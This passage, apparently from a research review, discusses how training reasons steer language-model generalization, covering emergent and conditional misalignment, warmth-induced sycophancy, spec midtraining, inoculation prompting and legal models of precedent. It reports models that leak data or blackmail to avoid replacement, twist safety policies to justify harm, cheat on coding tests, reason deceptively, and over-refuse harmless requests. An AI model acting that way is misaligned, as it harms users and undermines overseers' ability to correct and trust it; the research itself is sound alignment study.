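Reckless medical advice had a much stronger effect. It made all 12 open models misaligned, and early stopping never prevented this without losing more than a tenth of task performance. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that such advice is closely related to what they test, since many of their test sentences concern safety and harm. Some of this spread may therefore be less arbitrary than the spread from code, because someone who doesn't care whether patients live or die already has an attitude that bears on other people's safety.

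Other studies suggest that the figure of two out of 12 is too reassuring. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), training on insecure code reduced alignment in all four models tested: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models. This fits the finding that larger models are more susceptible, and the most capable models matter most. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes how common remedies can hide the problem instead of removing it, so that a model seems normal until a prompt resembles its training data. For example, adding a coding template to an ordinary question made GPT-4o give misaligned answers more often. A model that passes a standard set of questions may therefore have changed more broadly than the test indicates.

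### Broad improvement from health conversations

Narrow training can also make a model better in many areas, as Del Pinal and colleagues found for safety. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI studied this effect in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with conversations about health, and rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and caution about risks. They trained a second model for the same amount on the usual data alone, and compared the two on 19 evaluations unrelated to health.

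The model with the health training did better on 17 of the 19, by an average of 11.3 percentage points across all of them. Fourteen of the improvements were statistically significant. One evaluation showed a significant decline. These are four of the results, with higher scores meaning better behaviour:

| Evaluation | Usual training | With health conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Not cheating on impossible coding tasks | 0.136 | 0.400 |
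| Not being deceptive in written reasoning | 0.595 | 0.663 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.940 | 0.983 |
| General misalignment | 0.840 | 0.877 |

The last difference, in general misalignment, is not significant (p = 0.27). This is a slight limitation because that measure is the closest to what Betley and colleagues studied. The improvement on coding tasks is large, but a score of 0.400 still leaves a lot of cheating.

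The researchers also trained a model on similar conversations from 12 fields, including law and education, and it improved on 44 of 53 evaluations. On a representative set of ten evaluations, it improved significantly on seven. When the researchers kept the conversations the same but rewarded the model only for being helpful and following instructions, it didn't improve significantly on any of the ten. The improvement therefore depended on which answers the researchers rewarded.

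The model trained on all 12 fields refused 2.7% of requests in everyday conversations, up from 1.5%. In some of these refusals, the change may have spread too far, since a reason to avoid serious harm doesn't apply to harmless requests. Others may have been appropriate. The extra refusals don't explain all of the improvement, because the model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers counted only questions that neither model had refused.

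Jagadeesh and colleagues think that apparently unrelated evaluations may depend on the same underlying tendencies, such as honesty. A shared reason could also link them. If a model should admit its uncertainty to a patient because she needs the truth to make a decision, it should also admit to a programmer that it failed to solve his problem. A model that held that reason would probably improve in both cases.

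But a strengthened character could also explain these results. A conscientious doctor in a novel is unlikely to cheat on a coding test, whatever the novelist thinks about patients' need for information. Most of the evaluations test behaviour that a good reason and a good character would both improve, so they can't show which was responsible. They do show that a very broad change can be mostly for the better.

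### Unwanted effects of good traits

Training for a good trait can also have bad effects. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took real conversations with language models and rewrote the models' replies to be warmer, while trying to keep the content the same. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten conversations.

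The warm models made more factual mistakes, with an error rate 7.4 percentage points higher on average and 8.6 points higher on medical questions. The increase was 11 points when the user stated a false belief, such as that the Earth is flat, and 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad.

The researchers tested other explanations for the errors. The warm models did about as well as before on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, with one exception, and they still refused harmful requests. The researchers also trained three models on the same conversations to be cold and direct, and these made about as many errors as the originals, or fewer. Fine-tuning in general therefore doesn't account for the errors, though the warm and cold replies may have differed in ways other than warmth.

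Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that the models learned a connection from human writing, in which people who want to seem warm often avoid contradicting others. This is a particularly clear example of an association without a reason. Concern for a sad person is a reason to correct her gently, and perhaps to wait if the matter isn't urgent, but hardly a reason to tell her that the Earth is flat. The warm models made much the same mistake as the adviser did when she told patients a treatment nearly always works.

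The side effects of other values are more mixed. Arora and colleagues, whose study of 15 values found unwanted flattery, also tested their models on 500 harmful requests. Training for empathy, honesty or respect for the law made the models refuse more of them. Training for creativity reduced refusals more than training for violence or deception did, even though nothing about creativity justifies helping someone commit a crime. Models trained for justice also expressed fairness more often, but it is easy to think of reasons that support both of those values.

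They found that every value made the models more sycophantic, but they measured empathetic and validating language, and a model can validate a person's feelings without agreeing with her mistakes. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) measured inappropriate agreement directly, after reinforcement learning on 20 randomly chosen values. Models trained to emphasise self-expression agreed inappropriately more often than models trained to suppress it, but the opposite was true for intellectual objectivity and clinical precision. Whether a value encourages sycophancy seems to depend on whether the training for it rewards agreement.

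### What breadth is evidence of

Breadth is evidence of drift only if drift makes a broad change more likely than a sound general reason would. Let B be the observation that a change is broad, D the hypothesis that it is drift, and G the hypothesis that a sound general reason produced it. Bayes' rule, in the form that uses odds, is:

P(D | B) / P(G | B) = [P(D) / P(G)] × [P(B | D) / P(B | G)]

The left side is the odds of drift after the observer learns that the change is broad. The first term on the right is the odds before she learns this. The second, the *likelihood ratio*, is the probability of a broad change under drift divided by its probability under the other hypothesis. Breadth makes drift more probable if this ratio is greater than 1 and less probable if it is less than 1.

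Suppose an observer knows that the adviser has changed her mind about false reassurance. The adviser may have accepted the reason about people's need for true information. Alternatively, she may only have picked up a dislike of things that resemble the lies she used to tell. The observer starts by thinking that these are equally likely. All the numbers here are invented:

| What the observer learns | Probability if it is drift | Probability if it is the sound reason | Odds of drift multiply by |
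|---|---|---|---|
| The change is broad | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| She condemns novels | 0.6 | 0.02 | 30 |
| She has no objection to novels | 0.4 | 0.98 | about 0.41 |
| She objects to a broker's misleading chart, although every figure in it is correct | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 |

Learning that the change is broad lowers the probability of drift from 50% to 33%. Breadth counts against drift here because the reason for the change is so general that the observer should expect it to produce a broad change.

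If the observer then learns that the adviser condemns novels, the odds rise to 15 to 1, a probability of about 94%. If the adviser has no objection to novels, the probability falls to 17%, and if she also objects to the misleading chart, it falls to about 5%. (This treats the observations as independent once we know which hypothesis is true, which is only roughly right.)

The observer learns a lot from novels and the chart because the reason and the association lead to different judgments about them. A novel contains falsehoods but deprives nobody of information they need, while the chart leaves investors with a false picture of the fund without containing any falsehoods. The observer would learn much less from fifty more examples of brokers who lie, because an adviser with either attitude would object to nearly all of them.

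Breadth can also be strong evidence of drift. Suppose the adviser's only reason was a new law about how hospitals must word one consent form. If she were following that reason, a broad change would be unlikely. If its probability were 0.05 in that case and still 0.3 under drift, the likelihood ratio would be 6 in favor of drift, and the probability of drift would rise from 50% to about 86%.

Both good and bad training can have broad effects in language models, so it isn't obvious that breadth alone favours either hypothesis. Emergent misalignment is clearly a fault because of the content of the answers. No sound reason for anything in the training data would support telling people to rob a bank, even if that were the only unrelated answer that had changed. Likewise, the strongest evidence against warmth training comes from sad users with false beliefs, because a model can be kind to them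 without agreeing with them.

The OpenAI study would need similar cases to show whether the health conversations taught the model a reason for its behavior. Researchers could ask the model for a frank account of a historical poisoning, which sounds dangerous but helps nobody commit a crime. They could also show it a polite, cautious answer that leaves out the one fact a customer needs, and ask whether the answer is good enough. A model that had only learned a careful manner might refuse to give the account and approve the answer, while one that had learned to care about people's decisions should give the account and reject the answer.

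### Why a broad change may still deserve suspicion

An engineer could accept all this and still treat every broad change as a warning. The argument from Bayes' rule requires an estimate of how likely a sound reason is to produce a broad change. To make that estimate, she needs to know what the reason is and how far it extends. She usually can't observe the reason, and she may exaggerate how far it extends once she has seen the results.

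Mistakes can also be very costly. Let p be the probability that a change is drift, L the harm if the developer releases a drifted model, and c the cost of investigating. If an investigation would reliably find the problem, it is worth doing when:

p × L > c

Suppose the harm from drift would be 100 times the cost of an investigation. Even if breadth and the other evidence have reduced the probability of drift to 5%, the expected harm is still five times the cost of investigating. Breadth also increases the possible harm (L), which the likelihood ratio doesn't measure, because a model that has changed in many areas can do damage in all of them. A broad change may therefore deserve more attention than a narrow one even when it is less likely to be drift.

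This is a good argument for investigating broad changes, and probably for releasing them more slowly, but a weaker one for reversing them or for training models to change as little as possible. Reversal has its own drawbacks when the change was sound, as it mostly seems to have been in the health experiment. A rule that penalises breadth also does nothing about harmful narrow changes, such as a model learning to write insecure code while otherwise behaving well.

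The engineer's case is strongest when she can't run the tests that would tell a reason from an association. If she must decide today whether to adopt a new model that people will use to run a power station, and she knows only that its behaviour has changed in dozens of unexpected ways, she should keep the old model for now.

### Bad principles that spread coherently

An agent can also adopt a bad principle and apply it correctly, a possibility that the comparison between drift and a sound reason leaves out. For example, a model might come to treat a customer's interests as unimportant whenever they conflict with the seller's profits. It would recommend the more expensive drug, the riskier fund and the car with the hidden fault. It would not object to novels or poker, or suggest robbing a bank, because these are unrelated to its principle.

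Such a model might be harder to catch than an emergently misaligned one, because its answers would sound sensible and it could make consistent distinctions in difficult cases. If the observer tests only whether its judgments follow from some general principle, a model with a bad principle is as likely to pass as one with a good principle, so passing doesn't help her tell whether the model's principle is good or bad.

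Training that makes good behaviour more robust could make this problem worse. Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice. The model that had been trained on beneficial traits in 12 fields lost much less of its good behaviour outside medicine than a model that had not yet had reinforcement learning. The comparison doesn't show whether the beneficial traits or the reinforcement learning made the difference. The researchers warn that a harmful character might become entrenched in the same way, and call for research on preventing this "lock-in".

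To detect a bad principle, an observer has to evaluate the principle itself. She might ask the model why the seller's profits should matter more than the customer's savings, or ask the customers what they think of the arrangement. People will sometimes disagree about the answer. Jagadeesh and colleagues accept that people may disagree about their list of traits too, and say that the choice of values for advanced AI systems should draw on public deliberation and democratic input.

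## Whether the reasons given in training steer what a model generalizes

Suppose two trainees watch the same hundred consultations, in which the adviser always tells her patients the truth. One has read beforehand that people need true information to decide about their own lives, and the other that honest hospitals get better reviews. Both will probably be honest with patients, but only the first has a reason to object to the broker.

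Researchers can run a similar experiment on language models by keeping the examples of behaviour the same, varying the reasons given with them, and testing whether the models generalize differently. This is a stricter test than the comparisons in *Teaching Claude Why*.

### Model spec midtraining

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, separate the reasons from the examples by teaching the reasons first. A *model spec* is a developer's document describing how its model should behave and, often, why. The method has four steps:

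1. Write a spec that contains the desired behaviour and the reasons for it.
2. Generate a large and varied set of documents that discuss the spec.
3. Train the model to predict the text of these documents, after pre-training but before fine-tuning. This stage is called *midtraining*.
4. Fine-tune the model on conversations in which an assistant behaves as the spec describes.

Li and colleagues illustrate the method with fine-tuning conversations that express cheese preferences, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. Someone might prefer cream cheese because it is affordable, because it is American, or for no further reason, and the conversations don't indicate which. So the researchers wrote two specs, one that bases the preferences on affordability and another that bases them on a liking for American things. They trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1-8B on documents about each spec,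 then fine-tuned both copies on identical conversations.

The two models had learned the same preferences about cheese, but in tests unrelated to cheese, each extended them to the cases covered by the reason it had read. The model that had read about affordability preferred cheaper and more accessible items in areas such as art, transport and fashion. The other model took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

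There is a less interesting explanation, which is that the documents did all the work. A model that reads a lot about the appeal of affordable things may come to favour them without any help from the cheese. Li and colleagues found that models trained on the documents alone generalized less well than models that also had the cheese conversations. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, examined this more closely in six models. Let T be how strongly a model expresses a value in the tests. They calculated what amounts to:

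I = [T(documents and cheese) − T(documents only)] − [T(cheese only) − T(neither)]

The first bracket is how much the cheese conversations strengthen the value in a model that has read the documents, and the second is the same effect in a model that hasn't. If the documents change what the model learns from the conversations, the quantity I should be greater than zero.

Of the twelve results, covering six models and two values, six were clearly positive, one was borderline and five were indistinguishable from zero. For Llama, I was 0.16 for pro-American views, but slightly negative and not significant for affordability. In three of the models, training on the documents about America produced more pro-American views without the cheese conversations than with them. Baines and colleagues call the effects small and inconsistent. They had to reconstruct some of the data and scoring, and trained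 each model only once, so they may have missed some real effects. Still, the evidence that documents can shift a model's values directly is stronger than the evidence that they change how it generalizes from later examples.

### Models that face replacement

Li and colleagues also tested the method on more serious behaviour, using scenarios in which a model manages a company's email, discovers that it may be replaced, and can prevent this by doing harm, such as by leaking data or endangering an employee. The spec explains how fear of being shut down can distort a model's judgment, and why a model that knows little about its situation should distrust the thought that the end justifies the means. It also draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning examples were simple, single question-and-answer exchanges that looked very different from the tests.

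| Training | Misconduct, Qwen2.5-32B | Misconduct, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| No training on the spec | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning on good answers with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents about the spec, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

Baines and colleagues tested the models that Li's team had released and got similar results, with misconduct rates of about 3% and 11% after the full procedure.

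Both sets of models in the last two rows learned from good answers with reasoning, and one set also read the documents, so comparing them helps show what the documents added. Models that had read the documents did better than models trained on the reasoning alone, even when their own fine-tuning examples left out the written reasoning. But the study did not include a set of documents that described an AI calmly accepting its replacement without explaining why it should. Some of the improvement may come from reading millions of words about such an AI, whatever reasons they contain.

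Li's team also varied the number of fine-tuning examples from 1,250 to 80,000. With the documents, Qwen2.5-32B needed about 40 times fewer examples to reach a comparable result. Qwen3-32B needed about 60 times fewer if the examples had no written reasoning, and 10 times fewer if they did.

The advantage disappeared with the largest amounts of data, where fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on examples with written reasoning worked as well as the full procedure. Both brought misconduct close to zero. Li and colleagues suggest that midtraining may therefore add little when a developer does a lot of reasoning training, though they would need a harder test to be sure. The examples also contained reasons, so this result is not evidence that reasons are unimportant. With enough such examples, a model may not need to be trained on the explanation beforehand.

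### Why Claude's constitution explains its rules

Anthropic's current constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, explains most of its rules instead of only stating them. According to Li and colleagues, one motive is the hypothesis that a model that understands a rule's purpose can work out what to do in situations the rule doesn't mention.

Anthropic is also concerned about what a model might learn about itself from a narrow rule. If Claude is trained to recommend professional help whenever a conversation becomes emotional, even when this doesn't help the person, it might learn that it is the kind of system that cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to. This could then affect conversations that have nothing to do with emotions. The concern resembles the persona account of emergent misalignment, except that here the training examples look responsible.

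It is also easier to predict and check what a rule requires, and harder for a clever user to argue a model out of one, so Anthropic keeps a few absolute prohibitions. A critic of the constitution's general approach could argue that values are too vague to settle unfamiliar cases and that a longer list of rules would cover more of them.

Li and colleagues compared these approaches using three specs with the same five core rules. The first stated only the rules. The second explained the values and motives behind each rule. The third divided each rule into many subrules and was as long as the second. They used equal amounts of training data for each spec.

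Both longer specs reduced misconduct compared with the bare rules. Explanations had the clearest advantage in reducing what the researchers call policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its own safety policies to justify doing harm. Qwen2.5-32B did this 20% of the time after training on the bare rules, 12% with the subrules and 2% with the explanations. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%.

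We would expect this if the explanations worked as reasons. A rule about protecting the company's mission can seem to favour blackmailing someone who threatens it, unless the model also knows why the mission matters and what should not be done to protect it. The normative basis in Väyrynen's hedged principles plays a similar role. But the subrules also helped, which seems to count against the view that only reasons generalize. They may have covered more of the tested situations directly, or they may have been detailed enough for the models to infer the purpose of each rule. A trainee who reads twenty specific rules about what to tell patients can probably guess that their purpose has to do with patients' decisions.

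### The same refusals for different reasons

A developer can also put the reasons into the fine-tuning examples themselves. Del Pinal and colleagues, whose narrow training made models safer in many areas, used four different constitutions to do so:

- The consequentialist constitution judges actions by their outcomes.
- The deontological one forbids some acts whatever their outcomes, and forbids using people merely as means.
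- The virtue-based one, drawn from Aristotle, tells the model to pursue excellence in reasoning and conduct.
- The subordinate one tells the model to serve goals that humans set.

The researchers started with a Mistral-7B model that they had trained only to be helpful, and it gave unsafe answers to more than 90% of harmful requests. A larger model then rewrote its answers to fit each constitution. When asked how to ruin a coworker's reputation, for example, the assistant refuses in all four versions. It cites the damage to the whole team in the consequentialist version, the coworker's dignity in the deontological version, and its own honesty and integrity in the virtue-based version. In the subordinate version, it suggests talking to a manager.

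For the narrow training, they used 500 such answers about either harassment or illegal acts, along with 500 ordinary helpful answers. They removed any harassment examples that touched on chemical or biological weapons so they could later test the models on those topics. Even the least successful narrow model gave harmful answers about 56 percentage points less often than the original model.

All four constitutions favour refusing such requests, so this improvement doesn't show that the models had learned different reasons. The researchers also asked the models whether they would endorse 360 statements typical of different ethical outlooks, such as that some duties hold regardless of the consequences. Models trained on consequentialist refusals became more utilitarian and less deontological, and those trained on deontological refusals did the opposite. This was true even of models trained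 only on refusals to help with harassment or crime. The evidence for the other two constitutions is weaker. The original model already agreed with most statements about virtue, and the results for the subordinate models were less consistent, partly because one of them hedged so much.

A general tendency to be good can't explain why the consequentialist and deontological models moved in opposite directions, but shared vocabulary might. An answer about inviolable dignity uses much the same language as a statement about inviolable duties, and a model could agree with the statement without being prepared to act on it. A stronger test would use choices on which the theories disagree, such as whether the adviser should tell the injured man the lie that saves his life. A consequentialist model should tell it, and a strictly deontological one probably shouldn't.

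Del Pinal and colleagues argue from their results that developers should measure the *projectability* of a set of ethical principles, meaning how well a model trained on them continues to behave as expected in situations less and less like the training examples. They take the term from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Projectability can be coarse, if the model only stays safe, or fine-grained, if it also keeps the particular outlook of its constitution.

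Principles that work well in familiar situations do not always generalize best to new ones. The virtue-based model was the safest when the safety training covered many kinds of harm, but the consequentialist model was the safest when it covered only harassment. The researchers suspect that how far a principle generalizes depends partly on pre-training. If the pre-training data contains too little about a kind of character for the model to represent it clearly, the model may not be able to predict how that character would act in a new situation, even if the underlying ethical theory is excellent.

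These experiments used one small model with about 7 billion parameters. A larger model may have learned the theories in more detail and apply them to new cases more reliably, but it might also more easily learn to use a style of refusal only for harassment. Del Pinal and colleagues note that they tested only a couple of pairs of training and test categories, and only basic versions of each theory.

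### Explaining away

Reasons may also limit how far a change spreads. Suppose a visitor hears an adviser falsely tell a patient that a treatment nearly always works. The visitor might conclude that the adviser is dishonest. If he then learns that the hospital makes all its staff read this sentence from a script, he has less reason to think so, because the script already explains what he heard. Statisticians call this *explaining away*.

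Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, apply the idea to language models. Let π₀(y | x) be the probability that a model gives response y to prompt x before a round of training, and let q(y | x) be the probability of that response in the behaviour the training aims for. Leaving aside a term that is the same for every response, the training acts as if it gave the model this reward:

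r(x, y) = β log [q(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

Here β is a positive constant for how strongly the training holds the model to its old behaviour. The reward is large if the response is common in the target behaviour but the model would rarely have given it. Now add an instruction s to the prompt that asks for the unwanted trait. The instruction makes the response more likely by an amount A:

A(x, y) = log π₀(y | x, s) − log π₀(y | x)

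The remaining reward is then:

rₛ(x, y) = r(x, y) − βA(x, y)

Suppose the goal is for a model to give a certain response 90% of the time, and before training it gives that response 1% of the time without the instruction and 50% of the time with it. Training then has to make the response 90 times as likely without the instruction, but only 1.8 times as likely with it. Because the instruction already produces most of the behaviour, less of it has to come from a change in the model's character.

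The best-known use of this idea is *inoculation prompting*, in which developers include such an instruction during training and remove it afterwards. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on maths problems answered entirely in Spanish and capital letters. When they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to the training prompts, the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. When they trained on insecure code with an added instruction to be malicious, the model still learned to write insecure code but showed far less emergent misalignment. A similar-looking instruction that didn't mention any fault in the code had no such effect. The same mechanism could explain why training on insecure code that users had asked for did not make models malicious.

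The formula describes how much a model has left to learn while the instruction is present. Removing the instruction may not remove the unwanted behaviour, because that also depends on whether the model ties the behaviour to the instruction. Tan and colleagues found that telling an inoculated model that it writes insecure code could still bring out broader misalignment, even though that instruction was not part of its training.

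O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, combined inoculation with midtraining. They invented a word and trained the model on documents explaining what it meant. According to the documents, the word refers to a context in which AI systems may behave badly so that researchers can study their failures, but they behave well everywhere else. The team then fine-tuned the model on harmful advice, with the word in the prompt, and tested it without the word.

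The model gave harmful advice in 21% of cases, compared with 49% for a model that had seen similar prompts but not the documents. Its misconduct on broader tests fell from 41% to 17%. Harmless features of the training answers, such as being in German, still spread to other conversations. So an explanation that a model reads beforehand can affect which parts of its later training it generalizes. But ordinary inoculation prompting worked at least as well and was much simpler. The method was also unreliable on a smaller and a larger model of the same family, and prompts that resembled the training prompts could bring the harmful behaviour back even without the word.

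Explaining away uses the same kind of inference as the cheese experiment, but for a different purpose. An inoculation prompt makes bad behaviour weak evidence about the assistant's character, whereas the experiment's documents about affordability are meant to make a liking for cream cheese strong evidence of one particular value.

### When later examples contradict the reason

Baines and colleagues tested how firmly a model holds a motive it has learned from documents. They invented a trading port where AI clerks assign crews to voyages. In one set of documents, the clerks follow a charter that, among other things, gives priority to crews with fewer recent voyages. In another, the clerks try to maximise profit. The researchers then fine-tuned models on 8,192 examples in which both motives lead to the same choice.

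When the motives later conflicted, the model GLM-4.5-Air chose the charter's crew 90% of the time if it had read documents about the charter, and the cheapest crew 92% of the time if it had read documents about profit. This effect was much stronger than the one the same researchers found with cheese. But when they replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples (2%) with ones that favoured profit over the charter, the model that had read about the charter followed it only 13% of the time.

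This reversal may be less damaging than it looks. Profit fits all 8,192 examples, while the charter fits only 98% of them, so a learner biased toward a single motive that fits every example would learn the profit motive.

The same excuse doesn't work for the tests about being replaced. For those, Baines and colleagues swapped 2% of the good examples for bad ones, so the good principles still fitted 98% of the examples. Misconduct by Qwen2.5-32B still rose from 6% to 31%, though that was far below the 65% for a model that hadn't read the documents. But a trainee who understood why honesty matters, and saw the adviser lie in two consultations out of a hundred, would probably conclude that the adviser had made two mistakes.

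The port experiment also tested whether the motive extends to rules that the fine-tuning examples did not illustrate. The documents covered all seven of the charter's clauses that could decide which crew to choose, but in one experiment the fine-tuning examples illustrated only five. The main reason the documents gave for following any clause was that a clerk's purpose is to apply the charter exactly, and that reason applies equally to the other two. GLM-4.5-Air followed those two clauses 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model not trained on documents about the charter. For Gemma 3 27B, the increase was only from 26% to 37%. The gains were smaller when the documents described the two clauses without showing a clerk applying them.

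### Grasping a reason or learning an association

A sceptic can accept most of these results and still deny that the models grasp any reasons. On this view, the documents teach a model that certain things go together, such as cream cheese, low prices and being the assistant, and fine-tuning on one of them then brings out the others. The word "because" in a document would only serve to put two ideas in the same sentence.

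Tan and colleagues provide some support for this in an experiment with a smaller model. They first trained it to answer in capitals when the prompt called it Alice and in Spanish when the prompt called it Bob. After this training, a prompt that relied on one of these associations could serve as an inoculation, which it could not do before. Being called Alice is not a reason to write in capitals, so an arbitrary association can be enough for inoculation. O'Brien's documents may have worked in the same way.

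In *Constitutional Midtraining* (2026), Desiree Cho and colleagues trained models on documents based on Anthropic's constitution, as described in the University of Oxford's *New research investigates whether introducing constitutional principles earlier can improve AI safety*. These models did better than a control model on safety questions, including unfamiliar ones, and were less likely to resort to blackmail. Both advantages lasted through later fine-tuning. But the presence of the constitutional material mattered more than its structure, since neither the order of the values nor the inclusion of a passage of explicit reasoning made much lasting difference.

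Models could learn from reasons without benefiting from the extra reasoning, because the constitution is full of reasons and documents without the extra passages probably still contained many of them. The experiment therefore compares more reasoning with less, rather than some with none. Li's comparison of rules with and without explanations addresses the question more directly, and there the explanations did help, most clearly by preventing models from twisting the rules.

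Other results from Cho's study are harder to explain if reasons steer generalization. Some of the advantages faded after further fine-tuning, particularly when the models faced pressure or had to choose between conflicting values. An association may be enough to produce a good answer when nothing opposes it, but a model needs some sense of why the answer is good to resist pressure, and a view of which reason is stronger to resolve a conflict. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) also suggests that midtraining is a poor way to teach priorities. Only models that had seen their constitution from the start of pre-training ranked 16 values closer to its order than chance, and adding midtraining did not change this. However, with so few values to rank, no single training method differed significantly from chance.

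Models can also discuss a reason that no longer guides what they do. The charter model that switched to profit still knew the charter's clauses and claimed to prefer following rules to making money. In a reinforcement learning version of the experiment, a model often reasoned about the charter, sometimes repeating phrases from the documents word for word, and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. Baines and colleagues could not tell whether the model had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

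Some models may still grasp some reasons, and the two accounts predict the same behaviour in most ordinary cases. To test which is right, researchers could train one model on documents in which the assistant likes cream cheese *because* it is affordable. They could train a second on documents that mention affordability just as often, but in which the assistant likes cream cheese for its taste and doesn't care about the price. Both models would then be trained on the same conversations about cheese. If the first model has learned a reason, only it should start to prefer cheaper transport. If both do, associating cream cheese with affordability was probably enough. The sceptic has some grounds for expecting that result, since Baines and colleagues cite research in which models failed to learn properly from documents that contained negations, as the second model's would.

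## How the reach of a reason can be stated in advance

Because people can use a broad reason to excuse nearly any change after the fact, the adviser should write down beforehand which cases her reason covers. She can't list them all, so she needs a method for working out from the case she has considered whether her reason covers others.

Lawyers have long dealt with this problem. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, argues that AI developers share it, because they too use general principles and past examples to guide decisions in situations nobody has described yet. One method for addressing it comes from the law of precedent, and another, from AI research in the 1980s, relies on an explanation of a single case.

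### Three models of precedent

Courts in common-law countries such as England and the United States follow earlier decisions, or *precedents*. Theorists disagree about what exactly a later court has to follow:

- On the *rule model*, it must apply the rule that the earlier court laid down.
- On the *result model*, it must reach the same result whenever its own case is at least as strong for the winning side. The earlier court's reasoning doesn't matter.
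- On the *reason model*, it must respect the earlier court's view of which reasons matter more.

The philosopher John Horty (2025), who developed the reason model, compares these views in *The Logic of Precedent* using the example of a household. Jo lets Emma stay up to watch television because she is nine. The next day Jack refuses Max, who is twelve, because he hasn't done his homework. If Jo's rule was that children aged nine or over may stay up, and rules have no exceptions, Jack has broken it. Most legal theorists would let him *distinguish* the two cases by adding an exception to the rule, "unless they haven't done their homework".

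This freedom needs limits, or Jo's rule would not restrict Jack at all. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz proposed that Jack may only narrow the rule, and that the narrower rule must still give the right result for Emma. Jack can't replace it with "girls may stay up", because that would include girls of seven. He also can't restrict it to children who have finished their dinner, because Emma hadn't finished hers. Horty proves that a rule model with these two limits is equivalent to his reason model, which is some evidence that both describe the same practice correctly.

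### Horty's model applied to the adviser

Horty describes a case as a set of factors, each of which favours one side or the other. A court decides for one side and gives a reason U, which is a set of factors that favour that side and are present in the case. Let V be any set drawn from the opposing factors present, and W any set of factors for the winning side that contains U. By deciding as it does, the court accepts this ranking:

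V < W

W matters more than V. A later court may decide for either side, as long as it never ranks V above W once an earlier decision has ranked W higher.

For the adviser, the two sides are that a falsehood is wrong and that it is acceptable. Three factors count against a falsehood: a *decision* the listener must make that depends on the truth, the speaker's professional *oath* of honesty, and consequences that fall on *others*. Two count in favour: the *worry* the truth would cause and the listener's *request* not to hear it.

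| Case | Factors against the falsehood | Factors for it | Judgment and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The adviser falsely reassures a patient | decision, oath | worry | Wrong, because of the decision |
| The broker calls a risky fund safe | decision | worry | She must call it wrong |
| A patient has asked for cheerful answers | decision, oath | worry, request | She may choose: acceptable, because of the request |
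| An investor who manages her mother's savings has asked for good news only | decision, others | worry, request | She may choose: wrong, because of the effect on others |

Her judgment about the first patient ranks {worry} below {decision}, and below any larger set that contains {decision}. If she then excused the broker because the truth would worry his client, she would rank {decision} below {worry} and contradict herself. Under the result model, she could excuse him because he has sworn no oath, which makes the case against him weaker than the case against her own lie. That seems too lenient, because she never gave the oath as her reason.

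The patient's request is a new opposing factor. The adviser can accept the cheerful answer because of it, and so rank {decision, oath} below {request}, or she can condemn the answer, without contradicting anything she has said. The model shows which decisions are consistent, but not which one she should make.

Because the adviser has already ranked {decision} below {request}, she could no longer condemn the broker's lie if the investor were managing only her own money. The adviser may not have expected her respect for a patient's wishes to commit her to a view about finance. But the mother's savings are also involved, so she can condemn the lie for its effect on others and rank {worry, request} below {others}.

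In *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law*, Horty describes courts as building up a shared ranking of reasons in this piecemeal way. Someone who has the adviser's ranking can apply it to many cases she has never considered.

The ranking is reliable only if the list of factors is. If the adviser counts the broker's commission as a factor in favour of his lie, his case contains a new opposing factor, and she may distinguish it. Horty's definitions allow this, so she also needs to apply the test for ad hoc exceptions by checking whether she would let a doctor's commission count in the same way.

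Rigoni (2014), in *Common-Law Judicial Reasoning and Analogy*, reports a more general complaint from Larry Alexander and Emily Sherwin. They think limits like Raz's are illusory, because a judge can always rewrite a forbidden rule as an equivalent one that meets those limits. Rigoni defends reason-based accounts and replies that a judge who cites a new fact without believing it to be a reason is being deceptive. A judge can also deceive people under a strict rule model, by misreading the words of the rule. The reply seems fair, but it means the method restricts only people who use it sincerely.

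The model also assumes that a factor always favours the same side. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (2026), which uses Horty's earlier work on the logic of reasons in a design for ethical AI systems, makes the weaker assumption that what counts as a reason is typically stable across contexts, so that harm counts against an action in both therapy and transport. Holists can accept this weaker assumption because it allows exceptions. Disablers also fit the model badly. Ranking the patient's request above her need for the truth suggests that something still counts against the cheerful answer, but the adviser thinks that nothing does.

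### Explanation-based generalization

Most methods of machine learning compare many examples and look for what they have in common. Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli (1986), in *Explanation-Based Generalization*, describe a way to generalize from one example, provided that the learner already knows enough to explain it. The learner needs four things:

- a *goal concept*, which is what it is trying to learn to recognise
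- a *training example*, which is one case of it
- a *domain theory*, which is a set of general rules and facts
- an *operationality criterion*, which restricts the result to features that the learner can easily check.

In one of their illustrations, the goal is to learn when it is safe to stack one object on another. The example is a red box on a blue end table. The box has a volume of 1 and a density of 0.1, and the theory assumes by default that end tables weigh 5. The learner first proves that this stack is safe, because the box weighs 1 × 0.1 = 0.1, which is less than 5, and a lighter object is safe on a heavier one. It then works backwards through the proof and keeps only the conditions the proof depends on. The resulting rule is that an object is safe on an end table if its volume times its density is less than 5. The rule leaves out the colours because no step of the proof used them.

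To use the method, the adviser has to write down her theory of what is wrong with false reassurance:

1. If a speaker tells a listener something false and the listener believes it, the listener has a false picture of the matter.
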